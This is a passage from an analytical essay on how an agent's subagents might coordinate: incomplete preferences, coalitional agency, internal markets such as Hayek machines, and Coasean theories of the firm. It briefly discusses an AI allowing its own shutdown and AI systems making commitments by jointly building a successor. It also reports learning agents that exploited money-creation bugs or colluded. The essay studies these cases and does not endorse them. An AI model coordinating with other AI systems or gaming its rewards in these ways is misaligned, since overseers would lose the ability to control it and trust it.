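Small losses can also add up. If each of a thousand unsigned clauses is worth 0.2 to every part, each part forgoes 200, and one general contract covering them all would be worth signing if its transaction cost to each part were below 200. How united the agent becomes therefore depends on how fast the cost of a contract rises with the number of choices it covers. The all-purpose policy in Critch's theorem would be extremely costly to choose. If a simple general rule could capture most of the same gains, the case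 that the agent remains a coalition would be much weaker.

### Avoiding losses without a contract

Signing costs preserve incomplete preferences, but the subagents forgo some gains. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not forgo any. When John and David can get from mushroom to pepperoni only by way of anchovy, John's veto on anchovy leaves them with mushroom. Thornley blames the veto rule, under which subagents judge each swap without considering what might follow.

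He proposes a different rule, called Caprice. It excludes any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by every part's utility function and better by at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In the pizza case, Caprice excludes keeping mushroom, because the pair could end up with pepperoni, which both people like better. The pair takes anchovy, then either keeps it or trades it for pepperoni. The pair still has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, but it has not missed anything that both people would have liked better.

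An agent that did not foresee the offer of pepperoni might keep mushroom, but Thornley argues that this would not push it to complete its preferences either. Like a person who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won, the agent never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades will become available. He thought small examples implicitly assign most other trades zero probability. He expected agents to have more to gain from completing their preferences in a larger world with many more chances to trade.

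Thornley answered by applying the rule to gambles. Suppose pepperoni becomes available after the swap with probability q, and the pair plans to take it if it does. John expects 1 + 2q from this plan and 2 from keeping mushroom, while David prefers the plan at any value of q. Caprice rules out keeping mushroom if q is at least one half, but allows it if q is lower. A critic objected that the pair would then sometimes miss out on pepperoni and regret it. Thornley replied that John had a good reason to keep mushroom, since the swap would probably have left him with anchovy.

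Petersen supports this position with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans its preferences currently allow and drops any that it previously ranked below another of them. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule are invulnerable, including under uncertainty if they plan by working backward from their own later choices.

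Petersen also answered Wentworth's point about richer environments. The theorems apply to any number of choices or options, as long as some decision tree accurately represents the agent's situation. An agent that is badly wrong about its future options may still choose poorly, but so would an agent with complete preferences and the same mistaken beliefs.

These arguments show that a single agent can have incomplete preferences without losing out. They explain less well why separate parts would adopt such a rule. John has to give up mushroom first, and under Caprice the pair may then stop at anchovy, which he likes least of the three. If David still had his veto, he would use it to block pepperoni. John would therefore want a promise from David before the first swap, and that promise would be a contract. A designer or a training process could build the rule into an agent without negotiation,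 but parts that began with vetoes would have to bargain for it.

Thornley also acknowledges a weakness in his proposal. An agent with no preference between two options has no clear reason to stay that way, since acquiring a preference would not make it choose anything it currently likes less. Transaction costs strengthen his position, because if completing its preferences brings the agent no benefit, even a tiny cost is a reason not to do it.

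### Whether incomplete preferences would last

Even if nothing pushes an agent to complete its preferences, it might do so by accident. Each arbitrary choice could commit it a little further, until it behaved like an agent with a full ranking. Petersen calls this process trammelling and argues that it is limited.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent can foresee its possible choices. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off toward the hay at random. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule has not acquired a preference for hay, because its preferences allowed either plan at the start.

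Choices that the agent did not foresee are harder, and Petersen proves a bound for them. Suppose that the agent can rank all concerts and can rank all meals, but cannot compare any concert with any meal. However many unforeseen choices arise, the agent never has to develop a preference between the best concert and the best meal. The same is true of the best options when there are more such classes.

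The bound assumes that if an agent can compare A with B and B with C, it can also compare A with C. John and David's full menu violates this assumption. They can compare pepperoni with sausage and sausage with anchovy, since both like sausage best, but they cannot compare pepperoni with anchovy. Options that every part likes best are common enough that the bound may not apply to many realistic coalitions.

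Wentworth had a more basic objection. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, he thinks the trammelling has just happened all at once. Someone who wants an AI system to allow its own shutdown cares about what it does after choosing, and might not be much reassured that it could have chosen differently. Petersen replied that the options an agent allows beforehand reveal the gaps in its preferences. Both points seem right, but they answer different questions, since the mule's preferences are still incomplete even though its owner can no longer count on it to go to the water.

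### Ngo's coalitional agency

Thornley and Petersen still expect a capable agent to take every sure gain it can foresee. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks the obstacles to ideal bargaining should shape the theory of agency itself. He proposes what he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and these consist of smaller subagents. He presents the idea as a rough sketch.

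In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each value every additional cake as much as the last. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cakes to the person with the larger weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent about who gets them, so a tiny incentive could sway it to give them all to one person. They could toss a coin for the larger weight, but whoever lost would be tempted to break the agreement. The merger also relies on both of them reporting their utilities honestly, and either could lie.

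Ngo suggests that such parts would instead bargain over how to make decisions. They would look for an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each part does best by following. For example, one person can cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The parts could also vote between two options, or each take charge of one type of decision. A procedure can handle situations that nobody foresaw, whereas an agreement about outcomes would have to cover every possible situation. In Coase's terms, the parts would accept some inefficiency to reduce the transaction costs of writing and enforcing a complete contract.

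One commenter replied that Alice and Bob should be happy with a merger that gives all the cakes to whoever is cheaper to supply. Suppose their joint budget buys 12 cakes for one of them or 8 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. Splitting the budget evenly gives each person an average of 5 cakes, while spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives each an average of 6. Ngo agreed with the logic but said the deal would fail under slightly less ideal conditions. Each person would have a reason to lie about their costs, and whoever got no cake would want to leave.

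Another commenter pointed out that efficient arrangements maximise a weighted sum of utilities, and argued that the parts would accept only such an arrangement. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions and they cannot always consult, their choices will sometimes conflict. One spouse could avoid this by making every decision with both people's interests in mind, but the other would have little reason to trust that spouse to keep doing so. Both may prefer to keep some power and accept the waste caused by conflicting choices.

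The commenter's conclusion follows if commitments are costless, which Ngo denies. A third participant suggested that AI systems could make credible commitments by jointly building a successor and transferring their resources to it. Ngo thought this might work for systems with an explicit utility function, but not for a neural network that nobody can interpret. A system could also exaggerate its demands and then modify itself to make the exaggeration true.

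Another criticism is that close cooperation turns subagents into mere components. The critic's example was the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that a casual observer could mistake for a single jellyfish. The critic also noted that the best-performing learning systems do not look much like coalitions. Ngo replied that coalitions and ideal planners become alike only when an agent can plan well enough to take everything into account. Until then, the agent benefits from keeping parts that use different concepts, such as a rule of thumb for spotting clever plans that are likely to fail, even when the agent cannot identify the mistake. This is a plausible reason to keep specialised parts, but such parts, like the organs of a body, need not have goals of their own.

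### When every member gains by joining

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) presents a formal model that bears on whether parts would want to join a larger agent. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, assuming that agents tend to bring about what they predict. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this measure because most neural networks are trained to maximise the log-probability of their data. A member gains from joining a composite agent if its expected utility is higher under the composite's probabilities than under its own.

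The result depends on how the composite combines its members' probabilities. Linear pooling takes their weighted average. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to one. The table applies both methods, with equal weights, to drives that favour a short visit to a party but differ about the alternatives.

| | Short visit | Late night | Evening at home | Expected utility for company |
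|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
| Rest alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.533 |
| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |

Under logarithmic pooling, the drive toward company does better than it would alone, and by symmetry the drive toward rest does too. Multiplying the drives' probabilities sharply reduces the chance of any outcome that has a low probability under either drive, which makes the compromise more probable. Under linear pooling, both drives do worse than they would alone.

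Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, the composite's probabilities always lie between those of its members. If both members favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose.

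Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of agents cannot all benefit, whatever weights are chosen. A member can also gain without all of its own parts gaining. For example, the drive for company might benefit from joining the composite while one of its components, such as a wish to dance, does worse.

These theorems support the coalition view less than they may seem to. The model compares membership with a situation in which the agent's own probabilities determine what happens, as if it always got its way. In Coase's setting, a party compares a deal with what would happen if talks failed and the other party were still there. A drive that would lose from membership by the model's standard might still prefer a joint plan to deadlock. The model also has no transaction costs, so it cannot show that they keep parts separate.

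### Telling transaction costs from other costs

If every failure to agree counts as evidence of a transaction cost, no behaviour could count against the view that these costs keep the parts separate. The Coase theorem then becomes a tautology.

Schlag (2013), in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem*, raises a related problem. Legal scholars in the Chicago tradition often recommend laws that reduce transaction costs, but he argues that they have no theory that distinguishes these costs from ordinary production costs, so they cannot tell when reducing them would make the economy more efficient. Their advice may in effect subsidise some markets and penalise others on unclear grounds.

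The same difficulty arises inside an agent. If a person spends an hour deciding whether to go to a party, the hour might be a cost of bargaining between drives or part of working out a good plan. One way to separate the two is to ask whether an agent with a single utility function would also have to spend the time. Such an agent would still want to know who will be at the party and when the last train leaves, but it would not have to work out what the drive toward rest should receive in return for a late night. Only the time spent on that last question is a transaction cost.

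The signing-cost model avoids the tautology if the cost, the gain per use and the expected number of uses all come from evidence other than the parts' decision to sign. The cost and the gain must also be in the same units. The model then makes the falsifiable prediction that preferences will become complete once the expected gain from a clause exceeds its cost. If a conflict recurred daily and the parts left it unsettled even though a low-cost agreement would benefit both, the model would be wrong about that case.

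An experimenter could test the prediction in an artificial system by giving two modules conflicting goals and making each message they exchange use up some of their computing time. Increasing the time used per message should make them leave more conflicts unsettled, starting with rare or minor ones, while making a conflict more frequent should make them more likely to settle it. A control version with one combined goal would show how much computing time the task needs without bargaining. If the modules still passed up worthwhile deals when messages used no computing time, the cause would have to be something else, such as private information about their values or a dispute over how to divide the gain.

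## The view that prices can coordinate the parts

The parts of an agent may not need to agree on a joint plan if they can trade with each other at prices. Parts that choose a plan by contract each have to compare everything the agent might do, and they need to know much less to trade. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among its members, that no central authority could gather it, and that prices let people act on it anyway. A baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it, without knowing whether the harvest failed or someone found a better use for wheat.

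In an internal market, the parts of a system buy and sell resources or the right to act. Each part needs only the cost of its own step and the price the result will sell for. Researchers have built such markets in software since the 1980s, so there is more experimental evidence about prices inside an agent than about contracts inside one.

### Software objects that trade

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running large software systems as markets. They called the approach agoric, after the agora, the Greek marketplace. The traders would be objects, which are pieces of a program that hold their own data and respond to requests from other objects. An object would charge for its services, pay rent for the memory it occupies and bid for processor time.

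Trade requires property, and programming already had a form of it in encapsulation, which prevents one object from reading or changing another's data directly. The object has to send a request instead. Miller and Drexler wanted to extend this protection to memory and processor time, so that no object could take another's resources. Encapsulation would then supply the clear rights that Coase's neighbours needed before they could bargain.

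A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, applies the idea to garbage collection, the task of freeing memory that holds data no longer in use. Landlord objects own the storage and charge rents that they set by auction. An object that others rely on charges those clients a retainer fee, which helps cover its rent. When no client will pay, the object cannot pay its rent, and the landlord can reclaim the space. No part of the system has to survey all the others to decide what is garbage.

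Miller and Drexler acknowledged that trading itself uses computing time. If one person owns the machine and all the objects, the money only circulates, and the market is worth running only if the improvement in coordination from its prices outweighs the computing time used for bookkeeping. Agoric computing never became popular. One participant in the forum discussion *Why didn't Agoric Computing become popular* thought engineers would gain little from it because they already had solutions to the problems it addressed.

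### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

Credit assignment is a harder problem than storage, especially when a program takes hundreds of steps before it receives a reward, and engineers had no standard solution to it. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) traces the market approach to John Holland's bucket brigade. Holland's parts were simple rules, each with a condition and a message. When a rule's condition held, the rule bid to post its message. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid the rules that had just set up their conditions. Over many attempts, money would pass back, like buckets along a line of people, from the rules that earned the reward to the rules that had made it possible.

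Holland's system could create money from nothing, which led to inflation. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed learning systems that conserved credit, so that the total changed only through outside rewards and consumption. But an agent in one of his designs could still take money from others and use it in ways that did not help the system.

Another flaw in Holland's design was that many rules were active at once and usually shared any reward. A rule could therefore profit from being active at the right moment even if its action did harm. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, compare this to a common pasture, which herders overgraze because each gains from adding another animal.

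Eric Baum's solution was the Hayek machine, in which one agent at a time owns the whole world. Only the owner can act on it, sell it or collect a reward from it. The design follows three conditions that Baum and Durdanovic credit partly to Miller and Drexler: everything has an owner, trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If the agents also refuse any trade that would lose them money, a newcomer cannot profit at the others' expense, so it can profit only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

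### One auction in a Hayek machine

The agents in a Hayek machine are small computer programs, each with its own stock of money. They tackle a task through a series of auctions:

1. Each agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the world. The program returns an estimate of how valuable the resulting state would be, and the agent bids that amount or all its wealth, whichever is less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and becomes the owner of the world.
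3. The new owner carries out its actions and collects any reward that the world pays.
4. The system holds another auction, and the owner receives the winning bid. If the owner itself makes the highest bid, it pays itself and keeps the world at no cost.

Agents are created, taxed and deleted between auctions. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy the standard starting amount. In return, the copy pays its creator a tenth of its profits and a small fixed sum. Every agent also pays a tiny tax on each instruction its program runs, which favours fast programs. The system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital and returns the remaining money to its creator.

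The first agents are random code. They do not have to be sensible traders, because most that bid too much soon go broke.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose a task takes three steps, agents A, B and C each perform one, and the world pays 100 when C finishes. They win successive auctions with bids of 70, 80 and 90.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 to the previous owner | 80 from B | 10 |
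| B | 80 to A | 90 from C | 10 |
| C | 90 to B | 100 from the world | 10 |

The three profits and the 70 that A paid add up to 100, so the agents have divided the reward without creating or losing money. A earns 10 even though it acts two steps before the reward arrives, because it turned a state that cost 70 into one that B would buy for 80. If nobody would bid more than 50 for the state A produced, A would have lost 20. A does not need to know the final goal or which agents will act later.

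A mutated copy of C that performs the last step equally well can bid 95, replace C and still keep 5. B then receives 95 instead of 90, so its profit rises to 15, and a competitor can now afford to bid more than 80 for B's step. As competition continues, the price of each state rises toward its value. If the last step always succeeds, the state that B sells is worth 100, less the computing tax. If the last step succeeds only half the time, that state is worth 50, and an agent that pays 90 for it loses 40 on average.

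Baum and Durdanovic recorded a similar chain on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. In one solution, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The bids rose as the puzzle got closer to a solution. The last agent overpaid slightly, but it made a profit on other puzzles.

### What the Hayek machines learned

Most of the early experiments used Blocks World, where a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reported a Hayek machine that learned to solve such problems at any size, but it needed rewards for partial progress. Baum and Durdanovic's later version received a reward only when it had copied the whole stack and signalled that it had finished.

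They also gave the agents a function that counted how many blocks were already correct. With it, the system solved almost every problem with a stack of 100 blocks, and its best run solved nearly 90 per cent of those with 200. More than a thousand agents evolved into three types. A few cleared wrong blocks off the copy, most added blocks to it, and others declared the job finished. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single problem. Nobody had assigned these roles. They emerged because agents bid more for states with more correct blocks.

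Without the counting function, the system managed stacks of about 50 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic tried several other learning methods, and none got past eight blocks even with the function. The comparison is impressive but not independent, since they built and tuned the competing systems themselves.

Other puzzles were harder for the machine. Different runs together solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, and the best single run solved nine. On a fully scrambled Rubik's cube, the machine got about ten of the small cubes into place and then stopped improving. Prices can reward only steps that some agent has already learned to take, and the next useful sequence of moves was too long for random mutation to find.

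Baum and Durdanovic also tested their economic rules by breaking them. In one experiment, each agent's chance of winning an auction was proportional to its bid, so an owner could lose the world to an agent that valued it less. This version never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. When errors in the code let agents create money, they learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the task. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. These experiments are the best early evidence that property rights and conserved money were responsible for the system's success, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

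Kwee and colleagues tried to reproduce a later Hayek machine and found it difficult. When they supplied five agents that together could solve any Blocks World problem, the system built stacks of 30 within 1,000 attempts. When the system had to discover such agents, it got stuck at about five blocks. This suggests that these economies were fragile, but it does not refute the original result, because Kwee and colleagues had changed several details, including the size of the reward.

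Kwee and colleagues had more success with a toy problem that required memory. An agent in a small maze had to go east at one place and west at another that looked identical. They added one bit of memory that the agents could read and write. After about 1,000 attempts, the economy had learned to set the bit before reaching either place and to choose its direction accordingly. The population, which had once exceeded 1,000 agents, shrank to eight, all of which bid close to 100, the full value of the reward. Competition should have the same effect on the bids in the three-agent chain.

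### Auctions that reward honest bids

Competition pushes the price of a state up to its value only if rival agents bid close to that value. If the next-best bid for the last step is only 40, C can win with 41, and B receives 41 for a state worth 100 to C. If B has paid 80, it will go broke. Early market systems came with no proof that their agents would learn to bid what a state was worth.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the usual auction with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A part's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If winning is worth 80 to a part, bidding less can only make it miss a profitable purchase and bidding more can only make it buy at a loss, so bidding exactly 80 is best whatever the others do.

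What a state is worth to a part still depends on the next auction. The winner's profit is

r + γ × b_next − b_second

where r is the immediate reward, b_next is the highest bid in the next auction, and b_second is the second-highest bid in the present one. The discount factor γ makes later payments count for less. With γ = 0.9, honest bids in the three-step chain would be 81, 90 and 100. These are also the discounted values that a single planner would calculate for each step.

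Chang and colleagues prove that such bids form a Nash equilibrium, in which no part can gain by changing only its own bid. At this equilibrium, the part whose action leads to the highest total reward always acts, so the market behaves like a single agent with an optimal plan. If the task has a fixed number of steps, one can reason backward from the end. Honest bidding is best at the last step, where a part's value is just its reward, and this makes it best at the step before, and so on.

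The theorem assumes that every part can see everything relevant about the current state, and that each tries to maximise its profit in the current auction without strategising about later ones. It proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that parts that start out ignorant will learn to reach it.

The parts might instead reach a bad equilibrium. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the part that values winning less keeps acting.

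The Vickrey auction can also create money. If the highest bid is 500 and the second-highest is 80, the buyer pays 80 but the formula credits the seller with 500. Parts that act earlier then compete to produce a state that nobody really values at 500, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

To address both problems, they give every part a clone that can perform the same action. At the honest equilibrium, a part and its clone make the same bid, so the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Clones also add competition. In most of the experiments, a part and its clone shared one bidding network, so a part that learned to bid 100 would face another bid close to 100 and have to pay it.

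In one test, the parts had to move along a chain of states to reach a reward at the end. Without clones, the system failed to learn the best route. In some versions the bids fell almost to zero, and in another a part that moved away from the reward outbid one that moved toward it. The version that worked best had clones and credited each seller with the second-highest bid, which was the amount the buyer paid.

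In a larger test, the system had to open a door and reach a coloured goal by choosing among skills it had already learned. The market learned faster than a single network choosing among the same skills, and adapted much faster when the reward moved to a different goal. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were small and the results are averages over only three runs.

### Markets in pieces of the world

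All of these systems sell the whole world to one part at a time. An economy that worked this way would be very slow, because a baker would have to buy the entire country before baking a loaf. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this design a deep market. They propose a wide market, in which parts buy and sell separate goods and many can act at once. Each part then has to estimate the value of only the goods it uses.

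Prices in a wide market can pass backward through a production process. If a part turns one unit of ore into two units of steel, and steel sells for 3 per unit, it can offer up to 6 for the ore. The part that mines the ore can use that price to work out its own offers in the same way. This calculation is the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same rule to work backward from a network's error and calculate how each connection contributed to it.

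Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can carry out the same computation as a common type of neural network. In their construction, each layer of the network is a trader, and only the traders with the correct settings start with any money. The proof therefore does not show that trading would lead to those settings.

They report no experiments. They assume that some procedure finds prices at which supply equals demand, though computing such prices can be intractable. They also leave open how to define property when parts can see only some of what they own. They admit that trying out large numbers of simple agents is less efficient than backpropagation, which calculates how to improve each part. A hybrid might train the parts by backpropagation and use trade only to change how they connect.

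### Markets of language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, start the traders with something better than random code. Each agent is a pair of prompts for the same language model, one setting out when the agent may bid and the other what to do if it wins. Payments work as in a Hayek machine. Corrected versions replace agents that run out of money, and rich agents produce mutated copies. Most agents are restricted, for example to short answers or a single tool.

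Each agent's bid stays fixed for life. When a new agent first becomes eligible to act, the system sets its bid just above the highest competing one, so that it wins at least once. Bids that are too high then disappear because the agents making them go bankrupt, not because those agents learn to bid less. Qi and colleagues prove that the winning bids approach the value of the best available specialist if the same situations keep recurring, the payoffs stay stable, and the system continues to have a chance of creating near-ideal agents. The last condition is demanding because it assumes that good agents will keep appearing.

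They tested the market on five kinds of task. Lower scores are better in the last two rows.

| Task | Market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% for one agent with all the tools |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, for agents that share experience |
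| Chip design (energy × delay) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one agent with the same model |
| Data transfer (cost) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a program that evolves code |

The 57.0 per cent that Qi and colleagues emphasise in mathematics beats the single agent, but their average run does not. The market beat its comparisons on the other four tasks, though it is less clear how much the auctions contributed. In financial research, the average fell from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent when the researchers removed the auctions, but to 33.5 when they stopped copying successful agents and to 26.0 when they stopped replacing failed ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from evolution rather than bidding.

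Market designs have therefore matched or beaten some alternatives on some tasks, but none of these experiments shows one matching the standard methods for training a large neural network. The two recent systems depend on those methods. Chang and colleagues trained each part's bidding with an ordinary learning algorithm, and Qi and colleagues' traders all run on a pretrained language model. There is therefore better evidence for using prices to choose among capable parts than for using them to make parts capable.

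### How internal markets fail

A part may receive credit without contributing. In Eurisko, an early learning program by Douglas Lenat, some rules gained credit for discoveries that other rules had made. Baum guards against this by letting only one part own the world at a time, so that a part earns nothing unless another part pays for its work or the world rewards it. Paying several parts that act at once for a joint result raises further difficulties.

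Even strict ownership does not stop parts from colluding. In the three-agent chain, suppose C lets an accomplice, D, buy the world from B for 90. D does nothing and sells the world to C for 95. D makes 5 for no work, although every trade was voluntary and money was conserved. Qi and colleagues point out that transfers inside a cartel cancel out, so bankruptcy removes the cartel only if the group as a whole loses money. C and D together would still make 10. Their scheme would fail if an outsider able to finish the task bid more than 90, so the protection again depends on having enough competitors.

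Software can create more competitors by cloning agents. A person's drives cannot supply competitors so easily, because a person may have only one drive toward company. If only that drive can find the way to the party, nothing forces it to pay the others much for the chance to build on their work.

An owner can also keep the world indefinitely, because outbidding everyone else costs it nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small share of its wealth at every step, so that it loses money unless it acts usefully or sells.

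The failure closest to Coase's subject is a harm that no price covers, such as the damage a rancher's cattle do to a farmer's crops. Selling the whole world to one owner at a time prevents much of this, because a part that damages anything the next buyer cares about will get a lower price, just as someone who owned both the ranch and the farm would bear the loss from damaged crops.

But buyers can discount only the damage they can detect. Suppose one part of a robot gets it to the next room quickly by draining the battery, and no bidder can read the charge. The part will sell the new state at full price, and whichever part owns the robot when it stops will bear the loss. In Kwee and colleagues' maze, one bit of memory gave later agents information that they could not get by looking around. This suggests adding a battery gauge so that the parts can price the charge, though someone would have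 to know that the gauge was needed.

A wide market is more exposed to such harm because a part could damage goods that belong to others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rule this out by assuming that each part's actions change only the goods it owns. Under that assumption, the cattle of Coase's rancher could not damage the farmer's crops, so the two would have nothing to bargain about. Applying a wide market to a real task would require either dividing the world so that the assumption holds or letting the affected parts charge for the damage.

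### Whose goals the prices serve

In these systems, each trader's utility is the amount of money it has, so Hurwicz's condition for invariance holds. The rewards that supply the money come from outside, and the designer settled any conflict over what the system should achieve by choosing them. This makes it much easier for the traders to act as one agent than it would be for the drives toward company and rest. Such a market shows how parts with different abilities can pursue a goal chosen for them, but it doesn't explain how they would agree on a goal if they started with different ones.

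Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a variation closer to the conflict between drives, in which the reward is replaced with consumers who bid for the states they want. The drives for company and rest could be two such consumers, each with a budget. On Monday, staying out is worth 10 to the company drive and going home is worth 6 to the rest drive, so the company drive wins the evening and pays the rest drive 6. On Tuesday the values are reversed, so the rest drive wins and pays the 6 back. Each evening goes to the drive that values it more, and neither drive has to promise anything about the other evening.

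This works only while both drives have currency left to spend and value it at a constant rate, as with any currency between drives. Honest bidding is also no longer guaranteed, because the losing drive now receives a payment that depends on its own bid. If rest guesses on Monday that company will pay up to 10, rest can bid 9 instead of 6 and collect 3 more.

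## The view that costly bargaining leads to central control

Contracts, vetoes and auctions all take time that the parts of an agent could spend on something else. If the parts clash often, it may take less time to let one of them direct the others than to negotiate over each conflict. Economists call this a hierarchy and have used the cost of bargaining to explain why business firms exist. Some of them have since applied similar reasoning to the brain.

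### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone gives orders in an economy that prices can coordinate. A worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager told him to, not because the new department offered him more. Coase answered that using prices has costs, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to obey orders within certain limits.

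Such a contract also lets the employer postpone decisions. An employer hiring for a year can't easily say now what each day will require, and the worker may not care much which of several tasks he does. If they agree only on the range of tasks, they don't have to renegotiate whenever circumstances change.

Coase argued that one firm does not run everything because management becomes less efficient as a firm grows. Each additional transaction costs more to organise, and the manager makes more mistakes about where resources are most valuable. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as buying it outside. Coase expected firms to stop growing sooner if their transactions were far apart, differed in kind, or involved prices that often changed.

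The same reasoning can apply to an agent. Suppose its parts have many recurring conflicts, and settling each one by bargaining takes 5 units of effort. A controller can settle the first with 1 unit, the second with 2, the third with 3 and so on, because it has more to keep track of each time. It will handle five conflicts, breaking even on the fifth, and leave the rest to bargaining. If a better memory halves the controller's effort, it will handle ten. But if the better memory also halves the effort of bargaining, the number falls back to five. Coase made this point about the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of management. Greater computing power might therefore make an agent either more or less centralised.

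In Coase's account, a firm's manager has to organise work at a lower cost than the market does, because workers and suppliers can always go back to the market. A controller inside an agent doesn't face this pressure, because a drive cannot leave the person it belongs to. The controller might therefore stay in charge even where bargaining would use fewer resources, unless evolution or training corrected this.

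### Williamson's account of why bargaining becomes expensive

Coase did not say in advance which transactions a firm would organise more cheaply than a market, so his theory of the firm was criticised as tautological, as the Coase theorem was. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson tried to make the theory testable by identifying what makes bargaining costly.

Williamson's explanation combines three conditions. The first is bounded rationality: people try to act sensibly but cannot foresee everything, so their contracts have gaps. The second is opportunism, meaning that some people will mislead their partners or exploit those gaps. The third is specific investment, which is spending that loses much of its value outside a particular relationship. A party that could choose among many partners before investing depends on one afterwards, a change he called the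 fundamental transformation.

Suppose a supplier can spend 70 on a machine that makes parts worth 100 to one car maker. The machine would be worth 20 in any other use. Building it would create a gain of 30, which a price of 85 would split equally. But once the supplier has built the machine, it is better off accepting any price above 20 than walking away. If the car maker finds a gap in the contract and reopens talks, the surplus left to split is 80, the difference between 100 and 20, and an even split gives the supplier a price of 60. A supplier who expects to lose 10 this way will not build the machine.

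The difficulty disappears if any of the three conditions is absent. With perfect foresight, the two firms could write a contract without gaps. If neither was opportunistic, a general promise to treat each other fairly would be enough. If other car makers could use the machine just as well, competition among them would protect the supplier. When all three conditions hold, Williamson expected the parties to bring the transaction inside one firm. A single owner has no reason to exploit its own supply department, and can respond to surprises by giving instructions instead of renegotiating.

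The parts of an agent seem to meet these conditions easily. The drive toward rest has only one drive toward company to bargain with, so it depends on that partner from the start. If it gives up an early night in return for a promise, it gets nothing for the sacrifice when the promise is broken. Williamson's reasoning therefore suggests that hierarchy should be common inside agents, provided that some part can act as the common owner. But a firm's owner receives the profits of both departments, while neither drive benefits when the other gets its way, so whichever drive took charge would pursue only its own aim.

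### The puzzle of selective intervention

Williamson used the term "selective intervention" for a large firm buying many small firms, letting them run as before, and giving orders only when this would increase total profit. *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* (Foss, 2006) explains that Williamson considered this a fiction, because bringing a business inside a larger firm weakens its incentives. If it were possible, and orders were better for some transactions and prices for others, the large firm would never do worse than the small firms and would sometimes do better, so one firm should end up running the whole economy.

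Peter Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, traces the problem to commitment. The managers would have to promise to intervene only when there was a net gain, and such a promise is hard to make believable. Suppose that a unit can save 10 through extra effort that costs it 4. An independent firm would keep the 10 and come out 6 ahead. In a large firm, head office might promise the unit the same reward but later find a reason to intervene, such as a shortage in another unit, and take 7. The unit would then be left with 3, which is less than its effort cost, so if it expects this, it will not make the effort.

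Not all economists accept this argument, and Klein (2010) notes in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* that they disagree about what it means. Klein prefers Ludwig von Mises's explanation, that the difficulty of economic calculation limits firms, while Kenneth Arrow emphasised how information is organised inside firms.

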